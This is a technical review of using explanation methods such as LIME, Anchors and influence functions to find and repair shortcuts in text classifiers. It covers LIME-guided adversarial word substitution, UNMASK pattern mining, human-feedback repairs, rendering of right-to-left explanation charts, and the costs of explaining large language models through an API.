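| | MR, random order | MR, LIME order | SST-2, random order | SST-2, LIME order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts (%) | 30.1 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 |
| Average queries | 157.2 | 153.3 | 148.1 | 132.5 |
| Words replaced (%) | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

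If the averages include unsuccessful attempts, LIME needed about 390 queries per failure found on MR, compared with 522 for the random order; on SST-2, it needed 363, compared with 461. This is a useful but modest saving of a fifth to a quarter.

LIME's advantage disappears when the API returns probabilities. Zhu and colleagues put LIME's ranking into a search that normally ranks words by deletion. The two versions were about equally successful, but the deletion version replaced fewer words (16.3% versus 17.4% on BERT). They also ran LimeAttack without a query limit against TextFooler, which uses probabilities and ranks words by deletion. On MR with BERT, LimeAttack succeeded 47.6% of the time with an average of 821 queries, and TextFooler succeeded 46.5% of the time with an average of 51. Deletion is therefore the better starting point for a developer who can see probabilities.

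Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, also used LIME to choose which word to change, then replaced it with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. They tested the altered texts on several available transformers, hoping that texts which misled some of them would also mislead a classifier they couldn't inspect.

The paper's evidence comes mostly from one text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." Of 12 versions that replaced "Poor" with a synonym, BERT wrongly labelled about 11 as positive, Funnel four, RoBERTa one and DistilBERT none. The version with "short stability" also misled three other classifiers, but it is barely English. In another example, "bore all the rest" became "yield all the rest", which no longer expresses the complaint. The paper doesn't report the number of queries or compare LIME with a simpler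 ranking, so it doesn't show whether LIME saves queries.

### Starting from the data

*UNMASK* looks for suspect patterns in the training data instead of in explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava gave the language model GPT-4o 5,000 examples from MNLI in batches of 40, without their labels, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. It returned 625, each with a short piece of code to detect the pattern. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote code that didn't. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172.

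The program then tested whether each pattern occurred with a label more often than expected by chance, correcting for the large number of tests. It required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and repeated the test on the 30% of examples it had set aside. It also discarded patterns that occurred in over 90% of the texts with a label, since these might define the class. It then grouped the remaining patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the highest combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

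The next step was a quick check on texts that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the check eliminated none of them. Only the counterfactual edits were left to distinguish patterns the models used from patterns that were merely correlated with a label.

GPT-4o wrote the edits, with instructions to remove the pattern, keep the correct label and not simply substitute a synonym. The pattern's code checked whether the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the edited text without seeing the intended label. If an edit failed either check, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

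The researchers measured how much the probability of the associated label changed between the original and edited texts in each accepted pair, then applied a paired *t*-test to the changes. They concluded that a classifier relied on a pattern if the average fall exceeded 3 points and was significant at the 1% level. This resembles the "tablet" test, but it also detects falls that don't flip the prediction, such as one from 0.95 to 0.70.

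| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Average fall on BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Common words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
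| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
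| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio of 2.86 that the paper's introduction gives for "never" belongs to the negation pattern in this table, which covers 21 words.

The last row is weaker evidence than "neither" suggests. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns the researchers confirmed. The main difference is that this pattern had only 27 pairs, and the researchers calculated that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect they observed. They still interpret the result as consistent with BERT not using the pattern, but "not confirmed" would be a fairer description.

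The procedure also lacks a control like "sofa". Rewriting a text might lower the classifier's confidence whatever the edit removed, and measuring this would require a control edit that changed as much text but kept the pattern. The RoBERTa results are somewhat reassuring, because the same edited texts had almost no effect on that model for three patterns, so the rewriting alone doesn't lower every classifier's confidence.

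A person audited 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But the code can accept an edit that a person might question. In the paper's example, an edit to a hypothesis about temples in Nepal removes "neither" and "no one" but adds "cannot" and "unknown". The program counts the negation as removed because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot".

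### Why sentiment and toxicity gave opposite results

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed no patterns for sentiment. They could test five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, using BERT with a single random seed, and the average drops were 0.26 and 0.67 points. Nearly all the patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". The researchers had expected this result because such words express what the classifier is supposed to detect.

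That conclusion is reasonable, but the test can't show that BERT ignores "excellent". The edit had to keep the review positive, so the edited IMDB review still contained many other words expressing the same opinion. The result means that BERT doesn't depend on the words that were changed when the rest of the text is also positive. It also doesn't show that the classifier is free of shortcuts, since the lists contained hardly any spurious candidates.

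On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled by people for toxicity, all ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Six contained names of religious, ethnic or other social groups, which are plausible shortcuts. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points on BERT. The procedure confirmed that the classifier relies on these insults, but it did not show that this is a mistake, since an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic.

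As on MNLI, the edits often removed several patterns at once, so some of the drop attributed to a religion's name may have come from removing an insult. When the edits had to remove one pattern and leave the others, nine of the ten still passed on BERT.

### Explanations or data first?

Four of the ten MNLI patterns concern word overlap or length. LIME can't represent these as word weights, so a developer who started from explanations would probably have missed the three patterns with some of the largest effects. Like DISCO, *UNMASK* doesn't depend on anyone happening to read the right explanation. A full MNLI run cost less than $10 in API fees, most of it for writing the edits.

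However, a search of the data needs a suitable collection of labelled texts, which someone testing a purchased classifier may not have. It also can't find a shortcut that the classifier learned elsewhere, for example during the pretraining of its language model, unless the same correlation appears in the data. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, it misses faults that nobody can write as a simple check on the text, such as reliance on topic or style. Explanations need only the classifier and some texts, labelled or not, and they can draw attention to a misread phrase like "not bad" even if it is too rare to stand out in the statistics.

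*UNMASK*'s patterns can capture associations that counting single words misses. On CivilComments, the ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults and included none of the eight annotated social groups, while *UNMASK*'s patterns covered six. *UNMASK* also compared its patterns with an unscreened list from a language model, but not with suspects from LIME or Anchors, so there is no direct measure of which starting point finds more faults.

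*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) presents a tool that helps the user find possible spurious correlations and then prompts a language model to write counterfactual texts based on them. The paper also describes Dynabench, a platform that shows people a classifier's predictions and explanations while they write texts to mislead it. A developer who has both the data and the classifier can do something similar by collecting possible spurious correlations from both and testing each one the same way on new texts, with a control.

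## Can people repair a classifier from its explanations?

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without machine learning experience could remove shortcuts from the newsgroup classifier by deleting words. They started with the worse of the two classifiers from their model-choice experiment, which scored only 57.3% on new web pages about Christianity and atheism.

### Deleting words in three rounds

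Ten crowd workers each saw explanations of ten predictions, with ten words in each, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers removed each worker's words from the training texts and retrained, producing ten classifiers. Five workers then repeated the task for each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and five more did so for each of the 50, producing 250. The workers judged the words only by their meaning and did not know that the web pages existed.

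Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the predictions than when they were chosen at random. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a graph. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three workers needed just under 11 minutes.

Each chain removed 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. Three rounds of ten explanations can show at most 300 different words, so with submodular pick the workers removed at least two thirds of the words they saw. They largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of the workers chose to remove 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose to remove 68.

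The experiment had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations, so it doesn't show how much more LIME helped workers than, say, a list of the words most unevenly split between the classes would have. The 250 final classifiers descend from only ten first-round ones, so they are not 250 independent repairs.

### Why this was an easy case

The classifier was an SVM that represented each post as a bag of words. Removing "posting" from the training texts removes it from the vocabulary, so the word cannot affect the retrained SVM's predictions. A transformer keeps its vocabulary even if the developer deletes words from the fine-tuning texts, so "posting" in a new text might still affect its predictions because of its pretraining.

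The bad words were also plainly irrelevant to religion. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that many of the faults studied in this kind of research are so obvious that simple preprocessing, such as stripping out punctuation and names, would remove them.

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained a convolutional network, which detects short phrases, on the newsgroup posts and measured how much human feedback improved it on the same web pages. The network had 30 hidden features, each responding to certain phrases. For each feature, ten crowd workers looked at a word cloud of those phrases and chose the class it suited, if any. When the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the researchers disabled that feature. They then retrained the final layer.

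They disabled about 14 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages and fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts. The improvement is real but moderate for a dataset with such obvious faults.

### New training texts from corrected explanations

Deleting a word everywhere is a blunt repair, since the word may be useful in some texts. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced CAIPI, which turns a person's corrections into new training texts:

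1. The program picks an unlabelled text, typically one the classifier is unsure about, and shows the user the prediction and its LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If it is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words, the user marks those words.
3. For each marked word, the program makes several copies of the text that differ only in that word and gives them the same label.
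4. The program adds the text and its copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

Suppose the user marks "tablet" in the positive review "I read it on my tablet and loved every page." The program might add copies of the review that replace "tablet" with "sofa", "train" and "phone", all labelled positive. Because the label stays the same when the word changes, "tablet" becomes a worse guide to the label.

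For a linear classifier that separates the classes by a margin, the effect is easy to work out. Two positive texts that lie exactly on the margin have the same score. If they differ only in that one contains "tablet" and the other "sofa", then

*w*(tablet) = *w*(sofa),

where *w* is the classifier's weight for a word. But equal weights need not be zero. If the program always used "sofa", it would add "sofa" to many positive reviews and could create a new shortcut. CAIPI can also take replacements from other training texts of the same class, which is risky for the newsgroup posts because "host" might replace "posting". It is safer to vary the replacements and correct texts from both classes.

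The clearest evidence for CAIPI comes from images. Teso and Kersting added a patch to pictures of clothing. The patch's shade revealed the label in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network scored 48% without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy of each training image. With more copies, it passed 85%, the score of a competing method that needs the network's gradients. However, a program marked the patch in every training image, which would be too tedious for a person to do.

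The test on text used a logistic regression and 20 Newsgroups posts without headers and footers. A simulated user treated about a fifth of the words as relevant and marked any others that appeared in an explanation. These corrections steadily improved the explanations. But the relevant words came from automatic feature selection, which can favour a frequent poster's name for the same reason a classifier does. The paper also made the new texts for this test differently, so it offers little evidence about replacing words in real debugging.

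*Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that CAIPI works with any type of explanation method, not just LIME.

### Rebalancing the data

A developer can also weaken a shortcut by changing how much each training text counts, as Ravuru and Srivastava did in one of their repairs in *UNMASK*. A common formula gives each text the weight

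P(feature) × P(label) / P(feature and label),

which makes the feature and the label statistically independent in the weighted data.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 newsgroup posts, with half from each class.

| | Posts | Weight of each post | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism, with "posting" | 218 | 0.50 | 110 |
| Christianity, with "posting" | 2 | 55 | 110 |
| Atheism, without "posting" | 282 | 1.38 | 390 |
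| Christianity, without "posting" | 498 | 0.78 | 390 |

"Posting" no longer predicts the class, but two Christianity posts now count 55 times each. The classifier may learn other features specific to those two posts, such as their writers' names. Reweighting therefore works best when a fair number of texts in the data contradict the shortcut.

When it doesn't, the developer can write counterfactual texts, for example by removing "posting" from copies of Atheism posts and adding it to copies of Christianity posts, leaving the labels unchanged. This avoids extreme weights but takes more work, and someone has to check that the labels are still correct.

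### Penalising marked words during training

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, object that counterfactual texts are expensive to collect and require someone to anticipate the bias. Their system, XMD, shows the user which words the classifier relies on, either in a single text or averaged over the training data. The user clicks on words that should matter less or more, and XMD retrains the classifier to minimise

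*L* = *L*(task) + *L*(explanation).

*L*(task) is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. *L*(explanation) measures how far the importance of each marked word is from its target, which is 0 for a word the classifier should ignore and 1 for a word it should use. If "muslims" has an importance of 0.6 in a hate-speech classifier and the user marks it for removal, its target is 0 and its squared error is 0.36. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the classifier less sensitive to the word.

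XMD needs access to the model's internals because it calculates importance scores from gradients. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) notes that importance scores can also come from altering the text. Even then, the developer has to change the training procedure.

Lee and colleagues tested XMD on sentiment and hate speech, using one dataset for training and three others to see how well the repair carried over. The table gives accuracy in percent for two versions of the penalty, one using squared errors and the other absolute errors. The hate speech results come from applying the penalty only to texts the classifier had labelled correctly.

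| Test data | No repair | Squared errors | Absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, same dataset (SST) | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Sentiment, Amazon | 89.1 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment, Yelp | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| Sentiment, film reviews | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Hate speech, same dataset (STF) | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Hate speech, HatEval | 88.2 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Hate speech, Gab Hate Corpus | 64.5 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
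| Hate speech, Latent Hatred | 67.2 | 67.9 | 64.9 |

The largest gain in the paper's main results is 12.5 points, on film reviews, although its abstract claims gains of up to 18% on data from other sources. The sentiment results are good overall, but the hate-speech results are mixed. Applying the penalty to misclassified texts instead raised accuracy on the Gab Hate Corpus to as much as 67.9%.

In these tests, no one used XMD to find the faults. The sentiment corrections came from words that people had already highlighted in the dataset, and the hate speech corrections came from a list of group names. The only test with people measured speed. Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text to correct explanations, compared with 110 seconds to mark the important words from scratch.

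### Repairing a fault that involves two sentences

Marking words helps little when the classifier's shortcut is word overlap between two sentences. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, therefore explained a BERT inference classifier with influence functions, which point to training examples instead of words. They picked five sentence pairs that showed the suspected fault and found 20 influential examples for each. One expert user scored every example from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the pair's misleading pattern. The program made ten reworded copies of an example for each point in its score, then trained the classifier further on these copies.

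HANS has three groups of sentence pairs, each built around a different misleading pattern. When the premise did not imply the hypothesis, the original classifier was right in 1% to 6% of cases, depending on the group. After the repair, it was right in 19% to 42%. When the premise did imply the hypothesis, accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points. Guessing would score 50%, and average accuracy across the groups rose from 51% to 61%.

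The user's scores made almost no difference when the program chose the five pairs at random. They helped mainly when someone already knew what the fault was.

These repairs require different kinds of access:

| Repair | What the person provides | Model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words and retrain | Irrelevant words | Not needed |
| Add copies with marked words replaced | Irrelevant words and correct labels | Not needed |
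| Reweight texts or add counterfactual ones | A suspected feature and sometimes new texts | Not needed |
| Penalise marked words | Words to ignore or emphasise | Needed |
| Train on copies of influential examples | Scores for training examples | Needed |
| Disable hidden features | Judgements of word clouds | Needed |

All six involve retraining, so someone who uses another company's classifier through an API can diagnose a fault with LIME but cannot repair it in any of these ways.

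### What the 2021 survey found

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies in which people, or programs simulating them, used explanations to repair language classifiers and question-answering systems. Ten studies worked with misleading patterns that occur naturally in datasets. The others created faults by training on too little data or adding wrong labels. Researchers generally knew about the natural faults beforehand, and five studies used the 20 Newsgroups dataset.

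Across the 15 studies, the most common form of feedback was marking words as relevant or irrelevant. Other studies asked people to correct labels, adjust word weights, judge rules or hidden features, or explain their reasoning. Seven studies recruited selected participants, three used crowd workers, four simulated the feedback, and one did not report its setting. Only two repaired pretrained language models such as BERT, and all used English.

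The survey found no wide use of these methods outside research. None of the studies measured all the work a repair takes, from generating explanations through collecting feedback to retraining. Most compared a model only with its earlier version or with variants of the same system, which left little basis for choosing between methods. Hartmann and Sonntag found the same lack of comparisons a year later.

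### Better repairs or just more trust?

Explanations can make people trust a classifier less, which is desirable when the classifier is faulty. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions in which a program learned to classify tiny black-and-white images. The sessions had the same examples and predictions but different explanations.

| Explanations | Believed it classified correctly | Believed it had learned the right rule |
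|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Became correct | 77% | 65% |
| Stayed wrong | 29% | 12% |

The students responded sensibly, but they knew the correct rule and only had to compare it with two highlighted pixels. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people had to notice an unexpected signal themselves, and explanations did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report mixed evidence on how explanations and feedback affect users' trust. Kaur and colleagues found that some data scientists overtrusted explanation tools because the tools were widely used and produced attractive charts. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that people lost trust when they saw explanations of a poor model and regained some when they could give feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the system improved. Users' trust therefore doesn't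 reliably show whether a repair worked, so the repaired classifier still needs to be tested.

### Explanations that people cannot read

People can't correct an explanation if they can't read its words. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) found this problem in LIME and SHAP charts for four languages written from right to left. The word weights were correct, but Matplotlib, the software that draws the charts, put the letters in the wrong order and did not join letters in Arabic script.

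They ran text-recognition software on 200 chart labels in each language and calculated the character error rate, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the recognised text into the correct word, divided by the word's length. They tested the default charts and a common workaround that rearranges the letters before Matplotlib draws them.

| Language | Version 3.10.8, default | Version 3.10.8, workaround | Version 3.11.0, default | Version 3.11.0, workaround |
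|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely solves the problem. The remaining error for Urdu is about the same as the recognition software's error on correctly drawn text. But the new version breaks the workaround without warning, because it reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. A team that upgrades should remove the workaround and ask someone who reads the language to check a chart. Zia and Malik did not test the charts with native readers.

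### How repairs go wrong

Deleting a word that an explanation flags can leave the classifier's shortcut in place. Suppose "posting" and "host" always occur together, and a linear classifier gives each a weight of 1. If the developer deletes "posting" and retrains, the weight of "host" can rise to 2, which leaves every prediction unchanged. A new explanation would correctly show that the classifier no longer uses "posting", even though the fault remains. Ribeiro and colleagues saw something similar when a classifier came to rely on posters' names instead of headers. Before deleting a word, the developer should look for others that tend to occur in the same texts and test them together.

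A correction that helps with one text can make the classifier worse elsewhere. The penalty on group names improved XMD's accuracy on HatEval but lowered it on the Gab Hate Corpus, with the same classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that a series of such local improvements can reduce overall performance.

People can misjudge the evidence a classifier uses. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the hidden features of a network that sorted product reviews by category. Disabling the ten lowest-rated features slightly lowered the network's score, so some of them had been useful. An explanation may faithfully show sound evidence that looks odd to someone who doesn't know the subject.

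Workers also kept features they should have questioned. In a network that distinguished surgeons from nurses, most workers approved phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which contain a relevant word but also reveal the person's gender. In another network, which detected abusive language, disabling the features rejected by workers unexpectedly increased gender bias. One annotator then disabled every feature involving gendered words, which reduced most measures of bias but lowered macro F1 by 4% on the original dataset.

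Combining several people's answers, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend, reduces individual mistakes but not shared ones. The developer can test each proposed correction by retraining the classifier with and without it and comparing the two versions on new texts. If a correction removes a word that only a specialist would recognise as relevant, a specialist should check the correction first.

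## What changes when the classifier is a large language model?

A developer can build a text classifier without training anything, by sending a large language model a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word", followed by the review. If the model runs on another company's servers, the developer reaches it only through an API, which takes in text and returns text. Gradient methods are then impossible, but LIME and Anchors still work because they only compare inputs with outputs. (LIME-LLM is the reverse case, since Mihaila and colleagues had a language model write the altered texts for a BERT classifier.)

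A large language model adds complications, though. Its answer is generated text, every query costs money, the same query can produce different answers, and the prompt contains instructions as well as the text to classify.

### Turning an answer into a number

LIME needs a numerical score for each altered copy of the text. Some APIs return the probabilities of possible next tokens, which the developer can convert into class probabilities. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) chooses a label word for each class and rescales the probabilities of those words to add up to 1. If "positive" has a probability of 0.60 and "negative" has 0.20, the positive class gets 0.75.

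Rescaling can hide how unlikely the model was to output a label at all. Label probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 also rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. This could easily happen on copies with half their words missing, so the total before rescaling is worth recording.

If the model answers with a free-form sentence, there is no label to score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, use a separate model to measure how close in meaning the answer to each altered input is to the original answer, and fit LIME to that similarity.

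### Working with labels only

Some APIs don't return probabilities. Anchors still works, because it only checks whether the predicted class stays the same. LIME has to score the predicted class as 1 and any other class as 0, as LimeAttack did, and this loses information. For "posting about faith", with all eight masks counted equally, LIME used the probabilities to give "posting" a weight of 0.7 and "faith" a weight of −0.1. The labels depend only on "posting", so with labels alone LIME gives it a weight of 1 and "faith" a weight of 0. The developer still finds the shortcut but can't see that "faith" affects the probability.

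Labels are even less informative when several words support the same answer. Suppose a review contains five words of praise, any one of which is enough to make the answer positive. If each word stays in a copy with probability 1/2, only one copy in 32 loses all five and changes class, so each word gets a weight of 1/16, or about 0.06. A hundred copies would include about three changes, too few to rank the words reliably.

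A language model may also give neither label when it reads a damaged copy, for example by asking for the full review. If the developer records these replies as 0, words that keep the text readable get positive weights whether or not they express an opinion. It is safer to count such replies separately and, if there are many, to try another way of altering the text.

Repeated queries can give different answers because many models choose tokens partly at random. A developer can take advantage of this by querying each copy ten times and treating seven positive answers as a probability of 0.7. With a fixed budget, however, new copies are usually more useful than repeats. Let *r*² be the variance left by the surrogate's imperfect fit and *s*² the variance of a single answer to the same copy. With *B* queries and *m* answers per copy, the variance of a LIME weight is roughly proportional to

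(*m* × *r*² + *s*²)/*B*,

which is smallest when *m* is 1, because the regression already averages over copies. Repeats are still useful on the original text, to find out how stable its label is.

Random answers can also leave Anchors without a rule to return. For an ordinary classifier, the whole text is always an anchor. If a language model gives a different label to the unaltered text 8% of the time, even the whole text has a precision of 0.92, and the search may find no rule that reaches 0.95.

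### Explaining the prompt

The developer has to decide which parts of the prompt LIME may alter. Deleting words from the instructions is usually a mistake, since a prompt without "positive or negative" no longer specifies the same task. Keeping the instructions fixed and altering only the review is simpler, but the resulting weights then apply only to that wording of the instructions. A developer who suspects that the instructions are at fault can remove larger pieces of them. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of language models that classify financial records, mentions earlier work that divides a fixed prompt template into segments for this purpose.

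Many prompts also include a few labelled examples, and LIME or Kernel SHAP can treat each example as one feature. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o by adding misleading examples to a sentiment prompt until accuracy fell below 80%. Removing every example with a negative weight raised accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 87.1% for random deletion. Someone who can't retrain a model can therefore still fix some faults that come from the prompt.

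### What one explanation costs

With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, explaining a 300-token text takes 1.5 million input tokens. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o, now an older model, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $3.75 and one-word answers add a few cents. For other models, the cost changes in proportion to their prices.

Deleting words shortens the copies and can nearly halve the cost, but replacing them with a placeholder does not. Instructions of 200 tokens add another million input tokens, or $2.50. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add 2.5 million output tokens, or $25. Without the instructions or reasoning, running submodular pick on 1,000 texts would still cost $3,750.

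| What the method removes from a 300-token text | Queries | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of words, default LIME | 5,000 | 1,500,000 | $3.75 |
| Random groups of words, fewer copies | 1,000 | 300,000 | $0.75 |
| Every combination of eight sentences | 256 | 76,800 | $0.19 |
| One of 225 words at a time | 226 | 67,800 | $0.17 |

Deleting one word at a time takes little compute but gives less accurate explanations. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared explanation methods by removing the words each ranked highest, and by keeping only those words. LIME and Kernel SHAP consistently did better than single deletions, including on a medical triage task where most probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

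Weighting whole sentences instead of words is often the better way to save money. With eight sentences, LIME can try every possible mask, so there is no sampling error, and each copy consists of whole sentences. But a sentence's weight doesn't show which of its words mattered. In a newsgroup post, the developer would learn that the header is important but not that "posting" is the reason. A second run can then alter only the words in the most important sentence.

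### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Liu and colleagues save money by running LIME on a small proxy model and using the result to explain the large one. They first test on up to 50 texts whether the proxy's explanations are at least 90% as good as those made from the large model. They judge an explanation by how well LIME's surrogate predicts the large model's answers on altered copies of the text. For each new text, they also check that both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they explain the large model directly, at full price.

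The paper reports that using a proxy model cuts the cost by about 89% while keeping over 90% of the usual fidelity. That saving is the best case for GPT-4o, with the proxy running on the user's own computer. On multiple-choice questions, proxies reached through an API saved about 71% on average.

For debugging, the more serious problem is that the proxy and the large model can give the same answer for different reasons. Any competent model treats "superb" as praise, so a proxy will often predict the large model's answers well. But if only the large model relies on "tablet", the proxy's explanation won't contain the word. The check on each text can catch this shortcut when it causes an error, because the two models will then give different answers, but not when it leads to the right answer.

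### Focus-LIME

A long document is harder still. A contract of 6,000 words has more words than LIME usually makes copies, so the regression can't separate their effects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use a proxy only to choose which part of the document to alter:

1. LIME explains the proxy's answer by paragraph, and the program keeps the highest-ranked paragraphs.
2. It splits those into sentences, runs LIME on the proxy again and keeps the highest-ranked sentences.
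3. It queries the large model on copies in which each word of the remaining passage stays with probability 1/2 and the rest of the document never changes.
4. It fits the usual linear surrogate to the large model's answers.

The test used yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The table shows how much deleting the highest-ranked words lowered GPT-4o's probability for its original answer on the contract questions.

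| Method | 10 words deleted | 50 words deleted | 100 words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy only, 10,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME, passage chosen by the proxy | 0.221 | 0.452 | 0.753 |
| Focus-LIME, passage chosen by GPT-4o | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.761 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they show that the small proxy model chose passages about as well as the large model did. Focus-LIME's advantage over ordinary LIME is weaker evidence, since 1,000 copies were too few for thousands of words. The paper doesn't compare Focus-LIME with applying LIME to sentences instead of words.

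In another test on contracts, the program highlighted twice as many words as lawyers had marked as evidence. It caught 91% of the lawyers' words, but more than half of the words it highlighted were outside the evidence. This test measures plausibility, and words that the classifier used as a shortcut would also be outside the lawyers' evidence.

If the proxy discards the paragraph that contains a shortcut, the shortcut's words stay the same in every copy and can't get a weight. The developer can partly check for this with two extra queries to the large model, one with only the text the proxy kept and one with only the text it discarded. If the first answer differs from the answer for the full text, or the second matches it, the discarded text deserves a closer look.

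### PLEX

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, July 2025) needs altered copies only for training. It ran LIME or SHAP on about 400 sentences per class and trained a small neural network to predict the resulting word weights. The network compares the classifier's internal representation of each word with its representation of the whole sentence. Preparing the data with LIME took about an hour for each task, and training took about six hours. After that, explaining a short sentence took 0.52 seconds, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with only 256 copies.

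The PLEX paper's abstract claims more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, while its introduction says "up to 92%". More detailed results for emotion classification show lower agreement. PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top two words overlapped by 55% and their top three by about 50%. The overlap rises again for longer lists, which the paper interprets as growing consensus. Some of that rise is automatic, because two lists that both include every word in the sentence must overlap completely.

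Agreement with LIME also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier. A network trained to imitate LIME will tend to reproduce LIME's mistakes, and its training sentences may not include a rare shortcut. When Rahulamathavan and colleagues removed the words each method ranked highest, accuracy fell about as much with PLEX as with LIME. This is better evidence, but it covers only ordinary texts.

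The classifiers in the PLEX paper were fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa with 110 to 355 million parameters, although its title refers to large language models. PLEX needs a classifier's internal representations, which an API for a commercial language model normally doesn't provide. A developer would probably also have to retrain PLEX after each repair, because fine-tuning changes those representations.

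### Asking the model which words it used

The alternative that takes the least computation is a single query asking the language model to explain its label. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) objects that the reply comes from another run of the model, with no necessary connection to the run that produced the label. LIME at least measures how the label responds to changes in the text. Experiments are needed to determine whether a self-explanation predicts such changes.

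In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible to reverse their own answer, and classify the edited version. In a second condition, each model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only those. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of edits that reversed the answer.

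| Model | Film reviews, edited directly | Film reviews, words named first | Inference, edited directly | Inference, words named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
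| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 92.0 |

Larger models did much better. Naming the words first usually made the edits match human annotations more closely, but it barely changed average success, which rose from 61.8% to 62.9%. A list of words can therefore look more convincing without being more faithful.

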